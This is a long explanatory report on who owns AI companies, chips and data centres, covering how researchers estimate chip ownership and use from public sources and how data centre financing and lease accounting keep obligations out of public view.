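# Could mandatory disclosure of AI ownership and infrastructure close the gaps in public data?

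## What AI ownership data is and who can see it

AI ownership data is information about who holds the companies, chips and buildings behind artificial intelligence, and on what terms. It covers the shareholders of the firms that develop AI models, the buyers of the specialised chips those models run on, the owners of the data centres that house the chips, and the banks and funds that lend the money. Competition authorities, export-control officials and financial supervisors each need some part of it. Outside government, people who study whether a few companies are coming to control the technology mostly rely on public-source research, meaning research that uses only information anyone can obtain, such as company accounts, news reports, analysts' published figures and visible construction. (Another name for it is open-source research, which has nothing to do with open-source software.)

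Companies need computing capacity, or compute, to train and run AI models, and it is scarce. Chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns and uses such chips. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, which usually means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and the largest is CoreWeave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, develop leading models but rent nearly all their hardware from these cloud companies. Google and Meta also develop models, but they own enormous numbers of chips.

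### Five things "owning AI" can mean

AI ownership can refer to shares in a developer, votes and board rights, legal title to chips and buildings, the right to use compute, or a lender's claim on the assets. Different parties often hold these interests.

Shares entitle their holder to part of a company's value. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took both figures from the company's final prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public (the main US form is the S-1). The name on a shareholder register may belong to a nominee or a holding company rather than the beneficial owner, the person or entity that ultimately holds or controls the shares.

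Data on share ownership may not show who controls a company's votes or board. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, but all their stock is non-voting. The seven co-founders together own about 1.7 billion shares, including some held as options, which is fewer than either Amazon or Google holds. Yet a company they set up owns a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

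Ownership in the everyday legal sense means title to chips and buildings, which can be hard to determine. Meta leases a data centre project in El Paso, Texas, but funds run by the asset manager BlackRock own 80% of it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising*. A holding company called Sopaipilla Investor holds BlackRock's stake and sold $12.55 billion of bonds against the project in 2026. This is a typical use of a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that sponsors set up to own and borrow against one asset. Public estimates of chip ownership follow title less closely. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally to show which companies control compute, and warns that outside investors may jointly own some of what it credits to a technology company.

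The right to use compute usually comes from a rental contract. Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 chip, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations, counts as 2.3. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while owning very little of the hardware. Companies often secure such capacity through a compute commitment, a contractual promise to pay for a minimum amount over several years. Anthropic has promised Google at least about $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, "regardless of actual usage", as Lichtenberg quotes from the prospectus. Such a promise can be an off-balance-sheet obligation, which the company does not record as debt on its balance sheet but may mention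 in the notes to its accounts.

If a borrower stops paying, the lender can go after whatever the borrower pledged. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 through a separate financing company, with chips as security. According to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the customer contracts behind the loan last about three years on average and the loan about five, so in the loan's final years the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers or on the value of the used chips. Lenders can also sell their claims if they find buyers. In September 2026, banks were quoting about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle-leased site in New Mexico at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, after efforts to sell the debt to a wider group of investors had stalled (CNA, *Oracle's $18 billion data center debt under pressure, FT reports*). That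 sale would have changed the creditors without changing anything at the site.

Any measure of concentration depends on which of these meanings it uses. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares, which runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose one cloud company owned every AI chip in the world and rented a quarter of them to each of four developers. The correct HHI would be 100², or 10,000, if shares were counted by title, and four times 25², or 2,500, if they were counted by use.

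### One data centre, several owners

Rights over AI infrastructure can be divided among several parties. Suppose a bank lends money to a special-purpose vehicle that owns a data centre. An operator builds and runs the data centre, and may also hold a stake in the vehicle. A cloud company leases the building, installs its own chips and rents the compute to an AI developer. The developer's fees cover the cloud company's rent, which the vehicle uses to repay the bank. The bank has a claim on the vehicle, the vehicle has title to the building, the cloud company has title to the chips, and the developer has the right to use them. The developer's shares and votes belong to investors and founders who are not named in the data centre's paperwork.

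The campus at Abilene, Texas, comes close to this pattern. It is the first site of Stargate, the programme under which OpenAI and its partners are building data centres in the United States. Crusoe (2025), the infrastructure company building the campus, announced a $15 billion joint venture to finance eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Its partners are funds of the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an advisory and investment business. The partners did not name the tenant or the source of the construction loans. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, names JPMorgan Chase as the arranger of the loans but describes the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler". An arranger puts a loan together and may sell much of it to others, so this does not establish who the lenders are.

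The public learned the tenant's name from the press. Oracle leases the site for 15 years and rents the computing power to OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion in Nvidia AI*, which cites the Financial Times. Oracle also reportedly bought the site's chips, about 400,000 Nvidia GB200s, for some $40 billion. OpenAI has confirmed that Oracle delivers the racks at Abilene and that OpenAI uses the site for training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). An outsider can therefore identify most of the chain, but not the lenders, by combining a developer's press release, a law firm's advertisement, reporting from a newspaper's sources and a customer's blog post.

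Even the name "Abilene" is ambiguous. Crusoe (2026) has since announced a separate 900-megawatt campus next door for Microsoft, which would bring the whole Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts. Attributing the whole site to Oracle and OpenAI would wrongly include the Microsoft campus.

Some parties with a great deal at stake hold none of the five kinds of ownership. SB Energy, a company of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own a very large data centre in Ohio for OpenAI. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of conditional lease and power payments to SB Energy, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Nvidia would have to cover those payments if the party that owes them did not. A researcher who knew the owner, the tenant and every bank could therefore still be wrong about who would take the loss if the project went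 badly.

### Public, confidential and compelled

How much of this anyone can check depends on the legal form in which a company gives up the information.

Public disclosure is information a company must publish for everyone, such as annual accounts and prospectuses. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee became known through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets. Disclosure duties normally have a reporting threshold, the size of a stake, deal, company or facility above which the duty begins. For example, an investor in a US-listed company must report a holding once it passes 5% of a class of voting shares. Much of what the public sees depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and what they count towards it.

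Under confidential reporting, a company must give information to a regulator, which cannot publish it in a form that identifies the company. The regulator can act on the information and can often release totals. The confidentiality is sometimes temporary. For example, Anthropic first submitted its S-1 to the SEC as a confidential draft so the SEC could review it before investors saw it.

A compelled study is a one-off inquiry in which an authority orders named companies to hand over information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, opened one into the deals between cloud companies and AI developers when Lina Khan was its chair. Officials can ask for the contracts themselves, whereas a standard form collects only the items its drafters thought to include. However, the answers cover only the chosen companies at one moment, and nobody has to update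 them. The authority may also be allowed to publish only part of what it received.

### Why a fact is missing

Facts about AI ownership stay out of public view for four reasons, and a new reporting duty would help with some more than others.

| Why the public lacks the fact | Examples | Who has it now | What a reporting duty could do in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is recorded but private | Shareholder lists of unlisted companies, leases, loan agreements | The company and the other parties to the contract | Cure the gap, by requiring publication of the record or its main terms |
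| It is published only as a total | Capital spending, customer shares | The company, in its internal accounts | Cure most of the gap, by requiring a breakdown in common categories |
| It was filed with an authority that must keep it secret | Merger filings, export licence applications | The authority | Little, since the company has already reported; the secrecy rule would have to change, or the authority would have to publish totals |
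| Nobody has compiled it | Final location and user of chips, who bears the loss if a project fails | No one in full; many parties hold fragments | Cure part of the gap, by making somebody create the record and keep it current |

Private records are the most straightforward case, because the document already exists. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Fortune (2026) reported that Google held roughly 14% of the company, a figure confirmed by court papers. Amazon's stake was less clear because part of it consisted of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon and Anthropic knew the conversion terms but had not disclosed them. Outsiders knew the size of Google's stake only because of a lawsuit, and lawsuits are a poor way to decide which ownership data becomes public.

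Published totals are hard to interpret because each covers several uses. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as well as its other products and outside cloud customers, and Google does not publish the split. Epoch AI can therefore say only that DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was probably between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Requiring companies to report the breakdown would narrow that range, provided that they all divided their chips the same way. If each drew its own line between research and products, the figures would be more detailed but no easier to compare.

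Some information is reported to the government but kept secret from the public. A company planning a large merger in the United States must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before it closes the deal, and the law bars both agencies from publishing the filing except in legal proceedings. A similar rule covers applications to the Commerce Department for licences to export controlled chips. More reporting under these rules does not help outside researchers, and new rules can add to these secret filings. If a government requires confidential reporting of a private contract, the regulator learns the terms but the public does not.

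Facts that nobody has compiled are the hardest to obtain through mandatory disclosure. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, but as Epoch AI points out, that customer may be a company that assembles servers, not the one that will run them. The servers' eventual owner may install them in another country and rent them out, and the renter may rent them out again. Microsoft, for example, gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. Each firm knows its own customer, but the chip designer may have no record of the final user. To identify that user, a disclosure rule would have to cover several firms along the way, some of them outside the reach of the government that wrote it. Smugglers who ship chips to China in breach of US export controls would not comply.

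As with chips, it is hard to work out who bears the loss if a project fails. An analyst would have to read the loan, the lease, the compute commitment and any guarantee together, and there may be no single party that holds all four. Who pays also depends on events, because a guarantee can be conditional, as Nvidia's is in Ohio. A complete set of documents would show who must pay in which circumstances, but the analyst would still have to judge how likely those circumstances are.

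## How researchers estimate AI chip ownership from public sources

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips vendors have sold in total and then divides that number among the buyers.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data centre revenue every quarter, separating computing products from networking equipment. Computing products, nearly all of them hardware, brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains how Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from this revenue. Epoch AI first splits the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors on earnings calls, then divides each model's share by an average price. Price estimates from press reports and analysts differ, so Epoch AI uses ranges. For Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes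 the H100, it assumes $25,000 to $32,000 per chip in 2024. At those prices, a billion dollars of Hopper revenue represents about 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the result when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure, perhaps because the assumed prices are too high or because some revenue was assigned to the wrong generation. Epoch AI did not try to fully resolve the difference.

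Researchers use different methods for other vendors. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and buys them through Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements to investors, and the price per chip from a model of what a TPU costs to make. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, Epoch AI originally inferred the number of chips from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that the estimate fell from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed how many it had deployed. The original estimate was nearly 80% too high, and nobody outside Amazon could have known the size of the error until Amazon published its figure.

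### Dividing the chips among the buyers

Nvidia reports revenue from its largest customers without naming them, and most of them are direct customers such as server manufacturers. Its remarks on earnings calls are more useful. In the quarters ending in April and July 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data centre revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which has no cloud business. With Meta added, the five hyperscalers would account for about 60%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that slightly over half came from "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant the top five, one more company than Epoch AI counted in the earlier figure.

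Epoch AI relies on financial analysts and industry research firms to split that half between companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, estimated in late 2024 how many chips each company had bought that year: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Both firms estimated that Microsoft bought about twice as much as any other company. Omdia's estimate is the only one for Oracle.

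Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate numbers of chips. For Meta, analysts' estimates range from about 8% to 10% of Nvidia's total revenue, and Epoch AI uses 9.5%. Data centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. If Meta bought only data centre products from Nvidia, it accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue (9.5% divided by 0.88).

That figure is for 2024, and Epoch AI found no newer split from the analysts, so it used Meta's capital spending (what a company spends on buildings and equipment) to update it. Meta publishes the total but not how much goes on AI chips. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. This seemed wrong because Meta was rapidly expanding its spending, presumably for AI. With a share of 13% to 14%, Nvidia hardware would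 have made up a slightly larger part, which seemed more plausible, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%. The extra two percentage points are worth roughly $4 billion of hardware, in a year when Meta's capital spending was $72 billion.

The evidence for this adjustment is limited. Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates Nvidia purchases directly from Meta's capital spending, and its central estimate for 2025 was 11%, the same as before the adjustment. Meta's own plans offer some support for a higher number. In January 2024 the company said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper sales, but it never confirmed the purchases.

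The companies' shares in Epoch AI's estimates must also add up to a total that matches what Nvidia said about its largest customers in each quarter. For the quarter to January 2026, Epoch AI scaled all five shares down to add up to 53%. Purchases by Microsoft, Meta and Oracle should also be in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2 to 1, in line with their capital spending. Because of these constraints, an error in one company's share can cause an error in another's.

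Big buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers account for a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is about 1.03 to 1.06. If Meta accounts for 13% of revenue, it therefore gets about 13.4% to 13.8% of the chips.

### How wide the ranges are

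Every step so far involves an uncertain input, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI publishes the median answer, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as its range. It estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.87 to 2.84 million. About a fifth of that total comes from chips made by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. AMD's customers are even harder to identify than Nvidia's.

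When two companies' estimated ranges overlap, their ranking is not always in doubt. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, all its large customers own more, and their ranking may stay the same. Epoch AI warns about this in its *FAQ*.

The ranges also don't account for mistakes in the calculation. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the group of unnamed owners. This had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data. Outsiders can check for this kind of error because Epoch AI publishes its code and records its corrections, but they can't check figures from research firms that keep their calculations private.

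CoreWeave shows how much even limited disclosure helps researchers estimate chip ownership. When it prepared to sell shares in 2025, the company disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. It went on to report its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had between 811,000 and 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The top of that range is 7% above the bottom, compared with 52% for Meta. The CoreWeave estimate still assumes that the company buys Nvidia's chip models in the same proportions as everyone else outside China. But the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

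### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share of Nvidia's chips alone is lower, around 60%. The difference comes mostly from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to those two companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google as the largest owner of AI compute, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips. Anyone calculating a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, for AI compute would start from shares like these.

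An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the hyperscalers' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The Oracle mistake may explain most of the difference between the newsletter's figure and the later one, since removing a million H100-equivalents from a total of 21 million would raise a two-thirds share to 70%. A rise of a few points between editions of these data can therefore come from a correction rather than from anything the companies did.

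All of these shares also depend on the unit used to compare chips. H100-equivalents measure only peak speed, but Epoch AI notes that chips differ in memory and software too, which matter for some work. Google's lead is the figure most sensitive to the choice of unit, because it depends on comparing TPUs with Nvidia's chips.

The ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, although Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an update to the sales data on 24 November 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. These are equivalent to 2 million H100s, or two-fifths of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of these chips may belong to Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom to own itself. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to end up with 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Researchers can therefore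 no longer assign every TPU to Google, and will need Broadcom or its customers to tell them how to divide the shipments.

### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. The estimates include compute for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
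|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of its own data centres |

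OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips that the ownership data already counts under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so adding the rented chips to the ownership totals would count them twice.

The estimate for OpenAI has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how this was converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A second calculation, based on reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, gave a very close result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had made no such disclosure, so the estimate for it relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI had obvious reasons to distort that number.

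An AI lab can use far fewer chips than its parent company owns, as Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind shows. Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents Google owned and assumes that 69% of them were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, so DeepMind's overall share is 46%, or 1.58 million. Only the fifty-fifty split comes from Google. Epoch AI acknowledges that the rest is uncertain, and calls its similar range for Meta's laboratory "pretty rough".

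Researchers also haven't settled what counts as a company's "use" of compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in much the same way, but OpenAI does not pay for that compute, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including or excluding this compute could change either company's estimate by 10% to 25%.

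The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. On these figures, the five developers use less than two-fifths of the total. The rest serves advertising and recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and many other customers. Google is estimated to own far more compute than anyone else, although its DeepMind lab uses roughly as much as OpenAI.

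### Counting from the buildings

Researchers can also estimate compute by studying individual data centres, which are too large to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database begins with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. AI data centres give off so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. These units, together with backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguish them from warehouses. Epoch AI measures the fans and counts the units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power the computers inside can draw.

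At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit document gives almost exactly the same capacity. Estimates are not usually this accurate. Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It once misidentified the type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

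Permits provide details that images can't show. Diesel generators pollute, so developers normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. For each building at the Abilene campus, Epoch AI compared six estimates of power capacity, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But plans change after developers file them, backup generators don't always match a site's full demand, and many local governments don't put permits online.

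A site's power capacity is not enough to determine how much computing it can do. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts of computing equipment could be about 69,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are Hoppers, or about 121,000 if they are Blackwells. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a building holds, it infers them from when the building opened and from Epoch AI's data on what the owner has bought. The building estimates are therefore not independent of the ownership data. They can confirm that a company has room and power for its supposed chips, but if the ownership data have the wrong mix of chips, the building estimates will tend to have the same error.

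Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in September 2026 that its database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the true total. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and together they could hold a lot of compute.

Even a perfect survey of buildings would not show who uses them or whether they are fully in use. The entry for Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* site lists Google as the owner of the chips and "Google DeepMind (speculative)" as the user. Moody's, which analyses credit risk for lenders, notes that a data centre can be complete but have no power, have power but no tested equipment, or be ready but only partly in use. Its paper on satellite monitoring also cites data from the imaging company Kayrros showing that construction at a meaningful share of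 projects did not match the announced timetable. Lenders have reason to pay for such images because a borrower may not report a delay promptly.

### Where the method stops

Six gaps remain after this work. For each gap, someone holds a record that would close it, though one of those records is unlikely to be covered by any reporting rule.

Analysts' research is the weakest evidence used to estimate how Nvidia's sales are divided among buyers. Epoch AI uses the part that analyst firms choose to share, and says its work is no substitute for the research they sell. Much of that research is not publicly available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the research company SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centres to companies. Buying access would not entirely solve the problem, because the analysts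 are estimating too. Each hyperscaler holds a purchasing ledger that would settle its share, since it records what the company bought from Nvidia and from server makers.

Epoch AI groups the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power as "Other". Neoclouds may own most of it, but there are dozens of them, and few disclose as much as CoreWeave. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that foreign governments promote, but this figure doesn't help divide the category because companies own most of those projects and many of the companies are neoclouds. Nvidia's internal estimate of sales by final customer would break up the group. Nvidia evidently keeps one, since it says in its annual report that it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and it has stated that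 76% of data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The estimate might still be wrong about who ends up with some of the chips, but it would be far better than a single category for everyone else.

Epoch AI's informal attribution also omits joint owners. It credits xAI with all of Colossus 2, a very large data centre near Memphis that xAI owns with outside investors. Each investor's stake and rights are set out in the operating agreement of the company that holds the site, and the investors and their lawyers have copies.

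Recorded sales overstate how many chips are running, because they include hardware that still needs assembling, shipping or installing. By the end of 2025, vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to enter service, and about 12 million if they take six. The lag can vary even within one company. CoreWeave reported a lag of about three months in early 2025 and of weeks by the end of the year. Public sources lack the acceptance records that show when each group of machines passed its tests and entered service. The data centre's operator holds these records, and often the customer does too.

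Epoch AI's ownership data show the nationality of a chip's owner but not the country where the chip is. American hyperscalers build data centres all over the world, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, which US export rules allowed as of early 2026. The data centre database gives locations for less than half of global compute. An owner's asset register, the inventory a company keeps for its accounts, should show which equipment is at which site, but normally only the owner and its auditors see it.

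Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because the people with the best records have broken the law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sold. Their medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both calculations rely on some of the same cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

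The brokers' sales ledgers would establish the total. For an individual buyer, an inspection can provide part of the answer. Press investigators found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Reporters could find the gap only because Nvidia had made an inventory and they had obtained the numbers.

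## How data centre financing leaves the public record

Satellite images show that Meta is building a very large data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but not that Meta owns only a fifth of it or that investors in the project's bonds are relying on Meta's promises. Those facts are in contracts, and accounting and securities rules largely determine how much of those contracts the public sees.

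### Meta's Hyperion deal

Meta calls the Louisiana site Hyperion. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, the investment firm that also helped finance the Abilene campus. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Meta expected the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion, excluding the chips.

Beignet Investor, a holding company that sits between Blue Owl's funds and the joint venture, borrowed the money by selling about $27 billion of bonds due in 2049. It sold them privately to large institutions, and the asset manager PIMCO was the main buyer. Meta does not owe the bondholders repayment. In Meta's El Paso project, Sopaipilla Investor has the same role as Beignet.

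The bondholders rely on Meta's rent. Meta agreed to lease the whole campus once it is ready, and the rent will pass through the joint venture and Beignet to the bondholders. But the leases initially last only four years, with options to extend, and few investors would lend until 2049 against four years of rent. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. For example, if Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the campus was worth $12 billion, it would owe the joint venture the $8 billion difference, subject to a cap.

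Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts Meta's guarantee at $28 billion and connects such arrangements to AI hardware's short life of about four to six years. A company that may want different equipment by then has good reason to prefer a short lease, and it gives the lenders the guarantee in return.

| Role | Who has it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The joint venture, held 80% by Blue Owl's funds and 20% by Meta | No accounts from the venture itself; Meta describes its involvement in the notes to its own accounts |
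| Borrower | Beignet Investor | No public prospectus, because it sold the bonds privately; the buyers received an offering document |
| Tenant | Meta | Leases that have not begun, in Meta's notes |
| Guarantor | Meta | The most Meta could lose, and whether it expects to pay |
| Lenders | Bond funds, insurers and other institutions | Depends on the investor; mutual funds list their holdings, private funds generally do not |

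Nearly everything an outsider can check comes from Meta, which must publish accounts because its shares are publicly traded. If the tenant and guarantor had been a private company, the same deal could have gone ahead with almost no public documents.

### Chips that one company buys for another

Investors now finance chips in a similar way. A vehicle set up in 2026 buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, supports the deal and so carries some of the risk on a product it has already sold.

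Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), described the general pattern in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 (extracts in Richter, 2026). Companies that depend on outside money have found it harder to issue ordinary bonds, so they borrow against data centres or chips. A larger company with better credit often guarantees the resale value of that collateral, so the lender can worry less about the borrower and about how fast the chips lose value.

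Broadcom and Anthropic are both listed companies, so each has to account for its own side of the arrangement (Anthropic's lease is one of many large commitments). The financing vehicle has no such duty as long as it raises its money privately. Anyone inferring ownership from sales would be wrong to assign these chips to Anthropic, which uses them but does not own them.

### When a debt reaches the balance sheet

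Meta's 20% stake does not by itself determine whether Hyperion's debts belong in Meta's accounts. US accounting rules have a test for "variable interest entities", which are, roughly, companies whose shareholders have put in too little money to carry the risk or lack the usual control. Another company must consolidate such an entity, which means adding all its assets and debts to its own balance sheet, if it meets two conditions. The company must have the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance, and it must be exposed to losses or benefits that could be significant to the entity.

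A company does not consolidate a venture it lacks power over, even if it could lose a lot of money on it. Meta has a lot at stake in Hyperion through the rent and the guarantee, so whether it must consolidate depends on whether it has that power, which is a matter of judgement. Meta manages the construction and the property, which looks like power, but a manager who carries out decisions that need the majority owner's consent may not have power in the accounting sense. Meta concluded that it did not have to consolidate the venture. If it had concluded otherwise, some $27 billion of debt would have appeared on its balance sheet without any change to the project.

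A company that avoids consolidation under this test must still describe its involvement with the entity in the notes, and disclose its maximum exposure to loss and how it calculated that figure. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Meta's maximum for Louisiana adds the rent to the guarantee. Both obligations concern the same buildings, and both depend on what Meta does as the tenant.

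A US company records a lease only once the asset is available for it to use, as Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* explains. The reasoning is that until the landlord delivers the building, the tenant has nothing to use and owes no rent. Until then, the company must describe in its notes any signed lease that creates significant rights and obligations, including any part it plays in designing or constructing the building.

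Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease in 2026 at $1 billion a year, for a data centre that opens in 2028. Its balance sheet shows no lease liability for two years, although the notes may mention a commitment of $15 billion. When the building opens, the company records the present value of the rent, meaning what the future payments are worth today. At an interest rate of 6% and with rent due at the end of each year, that is:

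$1 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) / 0.06 ≈ $9.7 billion

If the company signs for four years with options to extend, it counts the extra years only if it is reasonably certain to use them. Otherwise the liability on opening day is about $3.5 billion, even if the company stays for 15 years. A short first term can therefore cut the recorded liability by almost two-thirds.

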